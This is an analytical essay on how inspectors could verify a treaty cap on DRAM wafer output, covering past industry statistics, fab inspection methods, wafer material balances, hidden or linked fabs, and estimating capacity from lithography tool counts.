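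Without access to the fabs, an outsider can probably estimate a large company's DRAM wafer output to within about 10 percent, and the world total more closely if the errors partly cancel. That is accurate enough to expose a government that declared half its real capacity, but not to verify compliance with a cap that has a 5 percent tolerance.

### Earlier counts

The chip industry used to publish figures close to what a treaty would need. Under the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) programme, trade associations in the main chipmaking regions collected their members' wafer capacity and wafer starts. Each quarter they published the totals and the utilisation rate (starts divided by capacity). To add up wafers of different sizes, they converted them by area, so a 300 mm wafer counted as 2.25 wafers of 200 mm. The programme ended with the figures for 2011.

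Rival chipmakers evidently managed to agree on what counts as a wafer start and to report theirs regularly, at least while readers saw only totals. But membership was voluntary and nobody inspected the fabs. A treaty body would need each company's figures and would have to keep them from competitors, because companies that could see each other's monthly starts could more easily hold back supply together. Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices in the United States.

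Japan's monitoring of its chip industry in the 1980s went further because a government ran it. In September 1986 Japan signed an agreement with the United States, partly to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, then monitored each company's costs and export prices for each product. It also issued forecasts of supply and demand, which companies understood as guidance on how much to produce.

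The European Community complained to the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and a GATT panel published its findings in 1988 as *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors*. MITI had not legally banned cheap exports, but the panel found that MITI's requests, monitoring and forecasts together pressured companies so heavily that they amounted to an export restriction, which the trade rules did not allow. The panel also objected to delays of up to three months in issuing export licences.

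MITI obtained detailed data from a small group of chipmakers within months, which is encouraging. But the United States had to rely on Japan's own monitoring, and the two governments were soon arguing about whether it worked. In April 1987 Washington put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, partly because it believed companies were still selling below cost in other countries. Outside inspectors might have settled or at least narrowed that argument. Treaty drafters should also expect a challenge under trade law if a wafer cap reduces exports.

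### Inspectors inside the fab

An appendix to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* contains the most detailed published plan for inspecting chip fabs. The plan adapts methods from nuclear treaties to fabs that make AI processors. Little in it depends on the kind of chip, so most of it would also apply to memory fabs.

Suppose first that a fab declares its machines honestly but reports fewer wafers than it processes. To detect this, Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines or their power supply, checking what the fab buys, and monitoring everything that leaves the site.

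A convenient place to count wafers entering a DRAM fab is the machine that transfers blank wafers from sealed shipping boxes to the carriers, usually holding 25 wafers each, that travel around the fab. A sensor there could count each blank once. Counting at the lithography tools would be more complicated, because each wafer passes through them many times. The fab could bypass a single counter by opening boxes somewhere else, so inspectors would also need to control the other ways into the cleanroom.

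Electricity use is a cruder measure of how many wafers a fab processes, because fans, chillers and pumps run day and night to keep the cleanroom clean, even when few wafers are moving through it. A fab that cut production by a tenth would probably cut its power use by much less. Meters on individual tools would be more informative, although engineers also run tools for tests and maintenance.

Inspectors can compare a fab's purchases with its declared output. Besides blank wafers, a fab needs light-sensitive coating, specialty gases and polishing materials in quantities that depend on production. If it declares the same number of wafers as last year but buys 20 percent more of everything, inspectors have good reason to ask why. A move to a newer node could explain the increase, because it adds processing steps.

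The idea of monitoring exits comes from missile treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each posted inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants to check vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so one employee could carry out 25 of them in a bag, at a total weight of 3.2 kg. At the 2 TB per wafer used earlier, the bag would hold 50 TB of memory. Inspectors would have to search small packages or accept that they would catch only large, regular shipments.

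CXMT sells finished DRAM wafers as well as chips and modules, so whole wafers can leave its fabs legally. An inspector at the gate would need to match each box of wafers to a sales record and distinguish finished wafers from half-processed ones on their way to another fab.

The fab might also have undeclared machines. To find them, Baker suggests walking through the fab with the list of declared machines and checking the building against its plans for hidden rooms. Inspectors would repeat the check from time to time, and cameras or satellite images could show construction between checks. Monitoring the gates would also help, because a lithography tool arrives in many large crates. If a company has shut some tools down to stay under its cap, inspectors could put seals on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already verified about 25,000 seals when Baker wrote.

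All these checks would be more useful if inspectors gave little or no notice. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, inspectors can enter declared facilities on two hours' notice for certain checks, compared with 24 under the older rules. A fab could not strip a production line in two hours, though it could perhaps move a few wafer carriers next door. Baker also suggests that storage sites hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them on, so that inspectors who arrive unannounced can still find them. Similarly, a fab could report each delivery of blank wafers immediately and leave the boxes closed for two days.

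The inspection workload looks manageable, since the DRAM register would probably list a few dozen buildings and the IAEA already carries out about 2,900 inspections a year at some 700 nuclear facilities. However, a fab is more complicated inside than many nuclear sites, and an inspector with enough expertise to spot a false record would also have knowledge useful to a competitor. Baker tentatively rates his whole system as highly reliable, mostly because similar methods worked in nuclear arms control. This is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tried the system in a working fab.

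### The wafer balance

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it or stays inside. Inspectors at a DRAM fab could do the same with wafers:

*blank wafers received = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers in process + increase in the stock of blanks*

The last two terms are changes, because a fab always has some wafers on the line and some in the storeroom. If it has 300,000 wafers in process at the start of a quarter and 306,000 at the end, only the extra 6,000 belong in that quarter's balance. The equation also needs a term for test wafers.

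Here are invented figures for one quarter at a fab that declares 102,000 wafer starts a month.

| Over three months | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Blank wafers received, from suppliers' records | 345,000 |
| Increase in the stock of blanks | 5,000 |
| Finished wafers | 291,000 |
| Scrapped production wafers | 9,000 |
| Increase in wafers in process | 6,000 |
| Test wafers used up | 30,000 |
| Unexplained | 4,000 |

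The fab's own production figures agree with each other. Finished wafers, scrap and the increase in wafers in process add up to 306,000, which is three times 102,000. Inspectors find the missing 4,000 wafers only when they include the suppliers' deliveries, so a balance based only on the fab's records would prove very little.

A nuclear plant's material balance may show a small discrepancy because some material sticks in pipes and instruments have errors. Wafers can be counted individually and normally carry identification marks, so their balance should be close to zero. If it isn't, someone has made a mistake in the records or used wafers in a way the fab did not declare.

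Inspectors could not count 300,000 moving wafers by hand. They could take the list from the fab's tracking software and check a random sample against it. Baker gives a formula for AI chips that works for wafers as well. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one false item, inspectors need to examine

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

items, where *M* is the number of false items and *N* the total. If 3,000 of the 300,000 wafers have false records, *M*/*N* is 1 percent, and inspectors need about 230 wafers for a 90 percent chance of finding one. Wafers with false records would probably travel together, so each of the 230 should come from a different carrier. The method works only for wafers that are on the list. A carrier that the software has never heard of will not turn up in a sample drawn from it, which is why inspectors should also pick carriers off the track and look them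 up.

#### Test wafers, reclaim and scrap

Test wafers are probably the easiest place to hide production. In the example, a fab that used only 26,000 test wafers could report 30,000 and make products from the other 4,000. If it had reported 34,000, the balance would have closed and inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. They could compare the share of test wafers with the fab's past and with similar fabs, but the share also rises legitimately whenever engineers install new tools or introduce a new node.

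Fabs often reuse test wafers after a reclaim company strips off the films and polishes the surface. Wang and colleagues mention one such company, Zhiwei Semiconductors, in the same city as CXMT's main site. Suppose the fab in the example uses reclaimed wafers for 20,000 of its 30,000 test wafers without reporting the reclaimed ones. It could then turn 20,000 new blanks into undeclared memory, and the balance would still close. To catch this, inspectors would also need the reclaim companies' records and would have to count each reclaimed wafer as a separate delivery.

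Scrap offers a similar opportunity, so inspectors could require the fab to keep it until they have seen it. They could easily count whole wafers and could weigh broken ones. The 9,000 scrapped wafers in the example would weigh about 1.15 tonnes. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction of old AI chips and leave cameras running when they are away, which would work equally well for stored scrap. Companies would want the scrap ground up quickly because a competitor could learn a lot from it.

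#### What auditors already check

Financial auditors already do part of this work. CXMT keeps a running inventory of raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods, according to the 长鑫科技 prospectus. Its auditor, Deloitte, observed stock counts and used the results, and checked a sample of sales against orders, invoices, delivery records and customs forms.

Auditors look mainly for overstated sales, however, while a company that cheats on a wafer cap would want to leave production out of its records. Deloitte treated whether CXMT's reported sales had really occurred as a key risk, because a company that wants investors' money has a reason to invent them. Treaty inspectors could use the same stock records and counting routines, but they would have to start from the deliveries and the warehouse shelves and check that what they find is in the books.

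### Fabs missing from the register

Even a perfect count at every registered fab would not reveal a fab that a government has kept off the list. The IAEA's older nuclear safeguards had the same weakness. They concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspections were under way.

Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the inspectors had extraordinary powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The agency's routine procedures did not first lead it to the sites in any of the four states.

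A tip is of limited use if inspectors can't follow it up. The IAEA's older rules allowed special inspections of suspicious places, but the agency rarely asked for one without credible evidence of a violation. A DRAM treaty should probably let inspectors visit a suspected fab on much weaker evidence, but limit the number of visits so that governments don't use them to harass each other's companies.

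#### What a hidden fab would give away

A large fab is difficult to hide from satellites during construction, which takes years and requires a very large hall, heavy foundations and a good electricity supply. Once the fab is running, infrared images can show its heat. Baker mentions a simpler clue to a hidden nuclear plant, a roof where snow does not settle.

Heat and electricity use do not identify a fab, because a large fab draws on the order of 100 megawatts and so do many data centres and factories. Analysts would look for more specific signs, such as plants supplying purified gas and water beside the building. CXMT's wastewater contains fluoride and ammonia, and its exhaust needs separate treatment for acids, alkalis and organic vapours, according to the 长鑫科技 prospectus. Pollution permits and water samples could therefore help inspectors decide which of several warm buildings to visit.

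Suppliers also set up near fabs. Wang and colleagues describe a gas plant at CXMT's main site in Hefei that meets most of CXMT's gas needs, and a packaging and testing company that earns over 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT. Employees at such companies would know about a fab missing from the register. A government could also build the gas plant and the packaging line in secret, but then it would have more buildings to hide and more people to keep quiet.

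A fab inside an existing building is harder to detect. A government could equip one hall of a registered processor or flash plant for DRAM, and satellite images would show nothing new. Inspectors with access only to memory fabs would miss it too, so they would have to rely on records of what the plant buys.

#### Trade data

Import figures for blank wafers and chipmaking tools are public, and SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026) collects them every month. In March 2026 the value of blank wafer imports into China, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States was 5 percent higher than a year earlier but 40 percent higher than a month earlier. A hidden fab that started 15,000 wafers a month would add less than 1 percent to the number of blanks that the world's DRAM fabs use, and even less to the total for all fabs, so it would be undetectable among the monthly swings in imports.

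Customs data also usually record the value of wafers rather than their number, and mix wafers for memory with wafers for processors. They leave out blank wafers that a country makes for itself. Japan is a large producer of blank wafers, and China has its own suppliers.

The suppliers' delivery records would be far more useful, because a handful of companies make most of the world's 300 mm blank wafers. Inspectors could add up each supplier's deliveries and check that every box went to a known buyer. Even if the treaty limits only DRAM, they would have to include buyers that make processors or flash, since one of those could order extra blanks and pass them on to a DRAM maker. They would also need to count the blanks already in storage when the treaty takes effect, because a government that planned to cheat could buy several years' supply for a small fab beforehand.

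Equipment imports, which SemiAnalysis tracks, give earlier warning because fabs receive tools some 6 to 18 months before using them in production. In April 2026 China's imports of fab equipment were 7 percent lower than a year earlier, while South Korea's imports of lithography equipment had nearly quadrupled. A jump that large without a matching new entry in the register would deserve an explanation. Customs data don't include tools that a country makes at home, so this signal will weaken as China's equipment makers improve.

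Export values are close to useless at the moment because memory prices have risen steeply. In April, exports from the areas where CXMT has its fabs were worth nearly nine times as much as a year before, but their volume had grown far less. An analyst looking only at value might have wrongly concluded that China had opened several secret fabs. Weight is a better guide, and customs offices often record it.

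None of this would reliably reveal a small fab that a determined government had prepared for years. Trade data and satellites make a large hidden fab risky to build. They also make a smaller one more expensive, because its owners have to avoid the normal suppliers.

### Linked buildings and neighbours

A count can also miss a fab that shares work with the building next door. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two fabs connected by an automatic overhead track, which it calls a wafer bridge. Both belong to SMIC, a Chinese company that makes processors and other chips for its customers. One building was on the US government's list of restricted buyers. The other was officially for older technology, so it could still import many American tools. In the analysts' view, the bridge makes the two buildings a single fab for production purposes, although the regulations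 treated them as separate.

They argue that SMIC must be sharing tools across the bridge, but they do not document any particular wafer crossing it, and they were making a case for tighter export controls. The bridge matters for a DRAM treaty even if SMIC never misused it. A registered DRAM fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month could have a bridge to a processor fab outside the treaty. The processor fab could start another 20,000 blank wafers, carry out the first few steps and send them across. The counter at the DRAM fab's entrance would not record them.

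An accurate balance would expose this, because the DRAM fab would finish more wafers than it had started. But the extra wafers could return over the bridge before the last step and leave through the neighbouring fab's gate. Inspectors would have to count wafers crossing the bridge in both directions, or treat the two buildings as one site with a common boundary. The second option is simpler and harder to cheat, but inspectors would need some access to a processor fab, and its owner would probably object.

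The register should therefore count all buildings that a wafer can move between without passing a monitored exit as one fab, whoever owns them. Ownership is a poor guide because Patel and colleagues also found separate companies with fabs next to or across the street from restricted ones, including a neighbour of SMIC. They add that a company can deliver tools to a warehouse and move them into any fab later. The register would have to list those warehouses and record each tool's serial number so that inspectors could ask where it went.

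Neighbouring companies can have ordinary reasons to exchange wafers. Only a street or a wall separates CXMT's fab in Hefei from two packaging and testing companies, and finished wafers presumably go to them all the time. If inspectors drew the boundary around all three companies, they could ignore this traffic, but they would have more gates to watch and would have to deal with lawyers from three companies. If they left the packaging companies outside, they would have to match every wafer carrier that left the fab for those companies with one that arrived there.

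## Checking declared capacity against the number of lithography tools

Inspectors can count the wafers a fab starts today, but to enforce a capacity cap they also need to know how many it could start, which its owner has a reason to understate. They can check the declared figure against the number of lithography tools, because every wafer passes through these tools dozens of times and a fab can't process more wafers than its tools have time to expose.

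### Why inspectors can count lithography tools

Very few companies make these machines. ASML is the only maker of EUV tools and has about 83 percent of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Immersion tools, which shine longer-wavelength light through a thin layer of water, come from ASML and, in smaller numbers, from Japan's Nikon. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV tools and 131 immersion tools to the whole chip industry. A list of every EUV tool now in use would probably have only a few hundred entries.

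The machines are also hard to move unnoticed. ASML's current standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, costs about $180 million. The newest kind, High-NA EUV, has larger optics that print finer patterns. Each one weighs 150 tonnes, arrives in 250 crates, and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

ASML continues to support its machines after delivery. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes support engineers who work around the clock, hand over a report on the last 12 hours' problems at the end of each shift, and analyse data from the machines, which have more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. Inspectors could compare ASML's delivery and service records with the serial numbers in the register and look for tools that ASML had delivered but no longer serviced.

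The machine's own logs would be even more useful, since inspectors could use them to check how many wafers it exposed last month. But ASML treats customers' data as sensitive, so governments would have to require access by law.

### From tools to wafers

The upper limit on a fab's output follows from four numbers:

*monthly wafers = tools × wafers per hour × productive hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer*

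An average month has 730 hours. Productive hours are those in which the tool is exposing product wafers, so repairs, tests and waiting time don't count. Exposures per wafer includes only exposures on the type of tool being counted. If a fab has both EUV and immersion tools, inspectors do the calculation for each type and take the lower result. A fab whose EUV tools could handle 180,000 wafers a month and whose immersion tools could handle 150,000 has a capacity of at most 150,000 wafers a month.

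Inspectors can find the first number by counting. The other three are much less certain, as a recent attempt to estimate them from public information shows.

### The SK hynix order

On 24 March 2026, SK hynix announced that it would buy EUV tools for 11.95 trillion won (about $8 billion). Reuters' *SK Hynix Places Record $8 Billion Order for ASML EUV Lithography Tools* (2026) calls it the largest single order that an ASML customer has publicly disclosed. Two days later, Frederick Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (2026) used the order to estimate how many wafers an EUV tool processes in practice.

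Chen took the order to be for about 40 tools and assumed that SK hynix would use half of them to expand 1c production. From Korean press reports, he took the figures of five EUV layers for 1c and a planned increase of at least 100,000 wafers a month by early 2027. Five exposures on each of 100,000 wafers make 500,000 exposures a month, or 25,000 for each of the 20 tools. That is 833 a day per tool, or 43 an hour if the tool runs 80 percent of the time. ASML's roadmap lists the NXE:3800E at 220 or more wafers an hour.

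The company's filing does not settle any of these inputs. According to a summary by Daegeon Seok, a reporter at DigitalToday, it lists a price of 6.9134 billion euros, delivery in stages until 31 December 2027, and the purpose of supporting mass production on next-generation processes. The price includes installation and modification. The summary does not give the number of tools, layers or wafers.

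Other estimates of the order are lower than Chen's. Tom's Hardware puts it at roughly 30 tools. TrendForce's *SK hynix Commits $8B to ASML EUV Equipment by 2027* (2026) cites an earlier Korean report that forecast about 20 additional tools by 2027, at 300 to 500 billion won each. At those prices, 11.95 trillion won would buy between 24 and 40 tools. SK hynix was already building an expansion to match the order, though Chen thought it odd that the company had not announced one. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a prospectus for American investors, dates the first wafers at its M15X fab to the first quarter of 2026 and the start of construction at Yongin to February 2025.

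Chen's result also can't be used to estimate capacity, because he started from the planned output and worked back to the speed of the tools. An inspector who put 25,000 exposures per tool into the formula would get the planned 100,000 wafers again, whatever the tools could actually do.

Inspectors could turn to ASML for an independent figure. In the early years of EUV production, the company estimated that each EUV layer needed one tool for every 45,000 wafer starts a month. Chen quoted this rule in *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, a forum discussion from around 2020. ASML's tools reached 125 wafers an hour in 2018, or about 91,000 a month if run without a break, so the rule corresponds to tools achieving about half their nominal output.

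The table applies each rate to 20 tools and five EUV layers.

| Basis | Exposures per tool per month | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's assumptions | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| ASML's early rule | 45,000 | 180,000 |
| 220 wafers an hour, running 80 percent of the time | 128,000 | 514,000 |
| 220 wafers an hour, no downtime | 161,000 | 642,000 |

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest, for the same tools and the same number of layers.

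### Explaining the gap

One likely reason is the exposure dose, the amount of light each part of the wafer receives. EUV light arrives in relatively few photons, so a low dose leaves random flaws in the pattern, and engineers raise the dose to reduce them. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. If the light were on for 10 of those seconds (an invented figure), doubling the dose would add 10 seconds per wafer and cut the rate to about 136 wafers an hour.

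Downtime also affects how many wafers a tool can process. An EUV tool makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and some tin settles on the mirror that collects the light. According to Chen, cleaning the mirror took a few days every couple of weeks around 2020, and fabs also had to clean each mask after every 10,000 wafers. In his 2026 article, he suggests that SK hynix's tools might be in use only 20 percent of the time or less. That seems too low for a machine costing $180 million, especially since he cited availability of about 82 percent for the tools of 2020.

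SK hynix may also be buying tools before it needs them. Equipment usually arrives 18 months to two years after it is ordered, according to Nam's *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). ASML plans to raise its production capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, but its chief executive says even this will not meet demand. Eastmoney's *存储双雄争夺EUV光刻机* (2026) reports that by November, Samsung and SK hynix were both considering early orders because delivery times had reportedly doubled. TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026) interprets the March order as a way to secure priority with ASML. SK hynix confirms in its prospectus that it tries to reserve delivery slots early.

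New fabs fill up slowly. The first equipment for Yongin should support about 20,000 wafers a month, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). If SK hynix gave each of five EUV layers its own tool there, each tool would make only 20,000 exposures a month. This is less than Chen's figure, even though the tools would be working properly.

Some tools may be used to convert existing production to a newer node, which doesn't add wafers. SK hynix is converting production to 1c, which made up 13 percent of its DRAM output in the second quarter of 2026 and should reach 34 percent in the fourth, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026). Its older 1b node uses four EUV layers, one fewer than 1c. Converting 100,000 wafers a month from 1b to 1c takes another 100,000 exposures a month, or two to three tools at ASML's old rate.

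No public source shows how much each of these causes contributes. The last three concern how SK hynix currently uses its tools, which it could change within months. If inspectors accepted 100,000 wafers as the capacity of 20 tools, a fab with 20 tools might produce 180,000 or more by running them during idle hours, and the inspectors would have approved this in advance.

An upper limit should therefore use the best performance that the tools could plausibly reach. Inspectors could find the highest monthly output in ASML's records for the same model in any production fab at a similar dose, and add a small margin. The result would often be well above what the fab makes, so it would be far too loose for a cap with a 5 percent tolerance. But it would expose a fab that declared much less capacity than its tools could support, or at least oblige the owner to explain what the extra tools were used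 for.

Negotiators could also limit the number of tools directly, without converting it into wafers. If the treaty allows a country 20 EUV tools of a certain model, inspectors only need to count them. The country could still get more wafers out of each tool, but it could not add enough tools for a new production line.

### EUV layers at the large DRAM makers

The number of exposures per wafer varies a lot between companies.

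| Maker | Node | EUV layers |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 1b | 4 |
| SK hynix | 1c | 5 or more |
| Samsung | 14 nm (1a) | 5 |
| Micron | 1-gamma | Reportedly 1 |
| CXMT | All | 0 |

Samsung gave its EUV layer count in 2021 and has since moved to newer nodes, but no official count for its 1c node seems to be public. Micron first used EUV on 1-gamma and plans to use more of it on the next node, 1-delta. The count of one layer for 1-gamma comes from press reports.

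The differences are partly due to cost. Chen calculated around 2020 that immersion tools were four times as fast as EUV tools in practice, so a fab could make the same number of wafers more cheaply with immersion if a layer needed fewer than four passes. EUV tools have since become faster, but companies can still use either for many layers.

At ASML's old rate of 45,000 wafers a month per tool, Micron could put its entire estimated capacity of 385,000 wafers a month through one EUV layer with nine tools. An inspector who counted 20 tools would calculate a limit of 900,000, which is more than twice the estimated capacity and almost useless as a check. Inspectors would have to calculate Micron's limit from its immersion tools instead.

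The layer counts will probably rise. In 2024, ASML expected the number of EUV exposures per DRAM die to grow from 5 in 2025 to between 7 and 10 in 2030 (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML Investor Day takeaways*). With ten layers, the 20 tools from the SK hynix example could handle 90,000 wafers a month if they ran no faster, half as many as with five. A cap on tools would therefore become stricter as nodes advance, which would partly offset the growth in memory per wafer that weakens a flat wafer cap. Faster tools would make the tool cap less strict.

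### A fab without EUV

ASML has never sold an EUV tool to China, so CXMT has to make its finest patterns with immersion tools. It can split a dense pattern among several masks, then expose and etch each part in turn. Or it can expose a pattern of widely spaced lines once, deposit a thin film on both sides of every line and remove the original lines. This leaves twice as many lines, now made of film, and repeating these steps doubles the number again. The second method, called self-aligned patterning, needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching.

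Most published comparisons of immersion and EUV patterning are for processors. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7 nm processor needs up to 34 patterning steps with immersion and nine with EUV, a ratio of nearly four to one. Chen estimated four to one for Samsung's 7 nm chips. The ratio for DRAM could well be lower, because memory cells form a regular pattern that suits the self-aligned method. In his 2026 article, Chen puts the number of DRAM layers too fine for a single immersion exposure at about ten.

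The table's example is a fab like CXMT's, with 70 immersion tools, making a chip for which other makers would use EUV on five layers. The chip also needs 15 immersion exposures whoever makes it. Both the 15 and the 70 are invented, and the 70 was chosen so that the middle case matches the 350,000 wafers a month that analysts expect of CXMT. Chen put the real output of an immersion tool at 120,000 to 180,000 wafers a month, so the table uses 150,000. The table also gives the result for ASML's nominal 295 wafers an hour.

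| Immersion exposures replacing each EUV exposure | Total per wafer | Wafers per month at 150,000 per tool | At nominal speed, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 420,000 | 603,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 350,000 | 502,000 |
| 4 | 35 | 300,000 | 431,000 |

Inspectors know the speed of immersion tools better than that of EUV tools. An immersion tool's nominal speed is only 1.4 times its practical speed, whereas the ratio for EUV would be 3.6 if ASML's old rule still applied. But inspectors know less about the number of exposures per wafer. A company could hide capacity for 120,000 wafers a month by declaring 35 exposures per wafer when its process needed 25.

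Inspectors could check how many exposures each wafer gets without seeing any masks. A fab's tracking software records each wafer carrier's visits to each tool, so inspectors could pick some carriers at random when they entered production and count their visits over the following months. Some visits would be repeats, because fabs strip and re-expose wafers when a pattern comes out badly. The fab could also add unnecessary exposures to carriers it knew inspectors were following, so inspectors should also choose some carriers afterwards and compare their tracking records with the tools' own logs.

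### What makes the tool count less reliable

#### Faster tools

ASML improves its machines after selling them. The NXE:3800E originally handled 195 wafers an hour, and customers can upgrade it to 230. For a fab with 20 tools, that 18 percent gain adds as much capacity as between three and four more machines, without changing the tool count. The next model, due around 2027, should exceed 260 wafers an hour, and ASML is researching one that would reach 400 or more. In April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, four times as powerful as its 2018 version, though a commercial one is still some time away.

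A treaty could count each tool by its rated speed and require ASML to report upgrades. Export controls already limit such upgrades in China. When ASML services immersion tools there, it may not raise their throughput by more than 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware.

High-NA tools also affect the formula, because one High-NA exposure can replace two ordinary EUV exposures. A High-NA tool processing 175 wafers an hour would therefore replace 350 ordinary exposures an hour, about the output of 1.6 NXE:3800Es. Samsung and SK hynix plan to use High-NA in DRAM production by 2028. The effect may be small at first, since Samsung is considering High-NA for only one or two layers.

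#### Tools outside the DRAM fab

Samsung makes processors as well as memory, and both need EUV lithography. An EUV tool in a processor line can expose a DRAM wafer if engineers load the right mask and settings. Inspectors would set the limit on DRAM output too low if they counted only the tools in memory lines, and too high if they counted every tool Samsung owns. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's system revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so more than half of its machines by value went to other kinds of fabs.

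SK hynix's fab in Wuxi, China, can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, about 90 percent of them on the 1a node, according to a Korean news report that SemiWiki (2026) reproduces. The 1a node requires EUV tools, which SK hynix is not allowed to bring into China, so the company already does the EUV step in South Korea and the rest of the work in Wuxi.

Counting tools site by site would mislead inspectors in both places. In Wuxi, they would find no EUV tools and might conclude that the fab could not make 1a wafers. In Korea, they would find EUV tools that seemed to have no wafers to process. If 1a used one EUV layer, Wuxi's wafers would need about 167,000 exposures a month, or roughly four tools at ASML's old rate. As with linked buildings, inspectors would have to apply the formula to all the sites together. A country could also cheat by sending wafers to a processor fab in a state outside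 the treaty for the few steps that need scarce tools.

#### Second-hand and Chinese-made tools

Chipmakers resell lithography tools, and ASML sometimes buys them back, as it did with GlobalFoundries' EUV machines after that company abandoned its 7 nm process. A register based only on ASML's new deliveries would soon be out of date. Inspectors would have to track each machine by serial number through every sale until they saw it dismantled. They would also have to register the large stock of machines already sold. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 percent of ASML's immersion tools in 2024, before export controls tightened further, and many of those tools went to fabs that don't make DRAM.

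China is trying to make its own lithography machines. In October 2026 Bits&Chips, the magazine that van Gerven edits, reported that a Chinese start-up had presented a prototype EUV light source of 15 watts. ASML needed 250 watts to reach 125 wafers an hour. If speed scaled in proportion to power, a 15-watt tool would handle 7.5 wafers an hour. Running without downtime, it could support about 1,100 wafers a month if each wafer needed five EUV layers. A hundred such tools would add substantial capacity, but a light source is only one part of a working machine.

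Chinese immersion tools are a more immediate concern because China's DRAM makers already depend on immersion lithography. A treaty would need delivery records from Chinese toolmakers on the same terms as ASML's, but inspectors could not check those records against a foreign supplier's accounts. Unless China let inspectors into the toolmakers' factories, they would be relying on the government whose fabs they were checking.

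The definition of a lithography tool should also include machines that don't use light. Canon sells a nanoimprint tool that presses the pattern into the coating like a stamp. It handles 80 to 100 wafers an hour and aligns layers less accurately than EUV tools do. Tom's Hardware thinks its most likely use is printing repetitive memory patterns, mainly in flash.

#### New cell designs

Engineers measure the area of a DRAM cell in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip. Today's cells occupy 6F². In a 4F² cell, the transistor stands upright and the cell takes up a third less area, so 50 percent more cells fit in the same space. In 3D DRAM, manufacturers would stack many layers of cells on one wafer.

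The DRAM makers disagree about which design to pursue. *SK Hynix bets on EUV to extend 6F-squared DRAM* (Wang, 2026) reports that SK hynix plans to extend 6F² with EUV and keep 4F² and 3D on its roadmap, while CXMT is preparing to present a product with a smaller cell. Bits&Chips reported in October that Micron has ruled out 4F² and intends to keep shrinking its present cells until it moves to 3D.

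A 4F² cell mainly changes how much memory fits on a wafer, although it could also change the number of exposures. 3D DRAM is a larger problem for a tool count. Flash makers made a similar change when they began stacking cells. They deposit many layers and then etch deep holes through all of them at once, so they can add memory without much more lithography. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts lithography at 10 to 12 percent of equipment spending for flash, the lowest share of any major type of advanced chip. If DRAM follows, a fab might have lithography tools to spare, and the upper limit from the formula would be too high to be useful.

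### Counting etching and deposition tools

For such a fab, inspectors could apply the same formula to the tools that etch the holes or deposit the layers, because the slowest step in the process limits the fab's output.

Inspectors would have to count far more etching machines than lithography tools. If a deep etch took half an hour per wafer, one etching chamber, the compartment that holds the wafer, could process at most 1,460 wafers a month. A fab starting 100,000 wafers a month would then need at least 69 chambers for that one step, but only two or three EUV tools for one EUV layer at ASML's old rate. A process with many etching steps might use hundreds of chambers, though one machine often holds several.

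Because a fab has so many etching chambers, overlooking one matters very little, whereas inspectors who overlook a single EUV tool can miss 45,000 or more exposures a month. But small machines are easier to hide, and more companies make them, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and AMEC and Naura in China. Engineers can also switch a chamber from one step to another, within limits, by changing the gases and settings, so inspectors learn less from its presence about what the fab can produce.

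For today's DRAM, lithography tools are the better equipment to count. Counting etching equipment would be a useful second check at fabs like CXMT's, where self-aligned patterning replaces some exposures with etching and deposition. A company that declared few exposures per wafer should have a lot of etching chambers, and one that declared many should have enough immersion tools to perform them. Once 3D DRAM reaches production, the treaty body would have to determine which step limits output and change its method accordingly.

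### American licences for tools in China

The US government already controls how many tools enter some of the world's largest memory fabs. According to SK hynix's prospectus, the US Commerce Department gave the company permission in October 2022 to bring equipment into its Chinese fabs for one year. A year later, the department made SK hynix a "validated end-user", which allowed the company to import most equipment without individual licences. The department revoked this waiver in 2025, with effect from 31 December.

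SK hynix now has to submit a yearly plan of the American equipment it expects to need. In December 2025 it received a licence for 2026, so in practice it does not have to apply separately for each approved machine. American officials intended these licences to fix the quantities of tools, parts and materials for each site, so that the fabs could keep running but not upgrade or expand, according to Notebookcheck's *US to replace Samsung and SK hynix China fab VEUs* (September 2025). The plan also applied to Samsung's fab in China.

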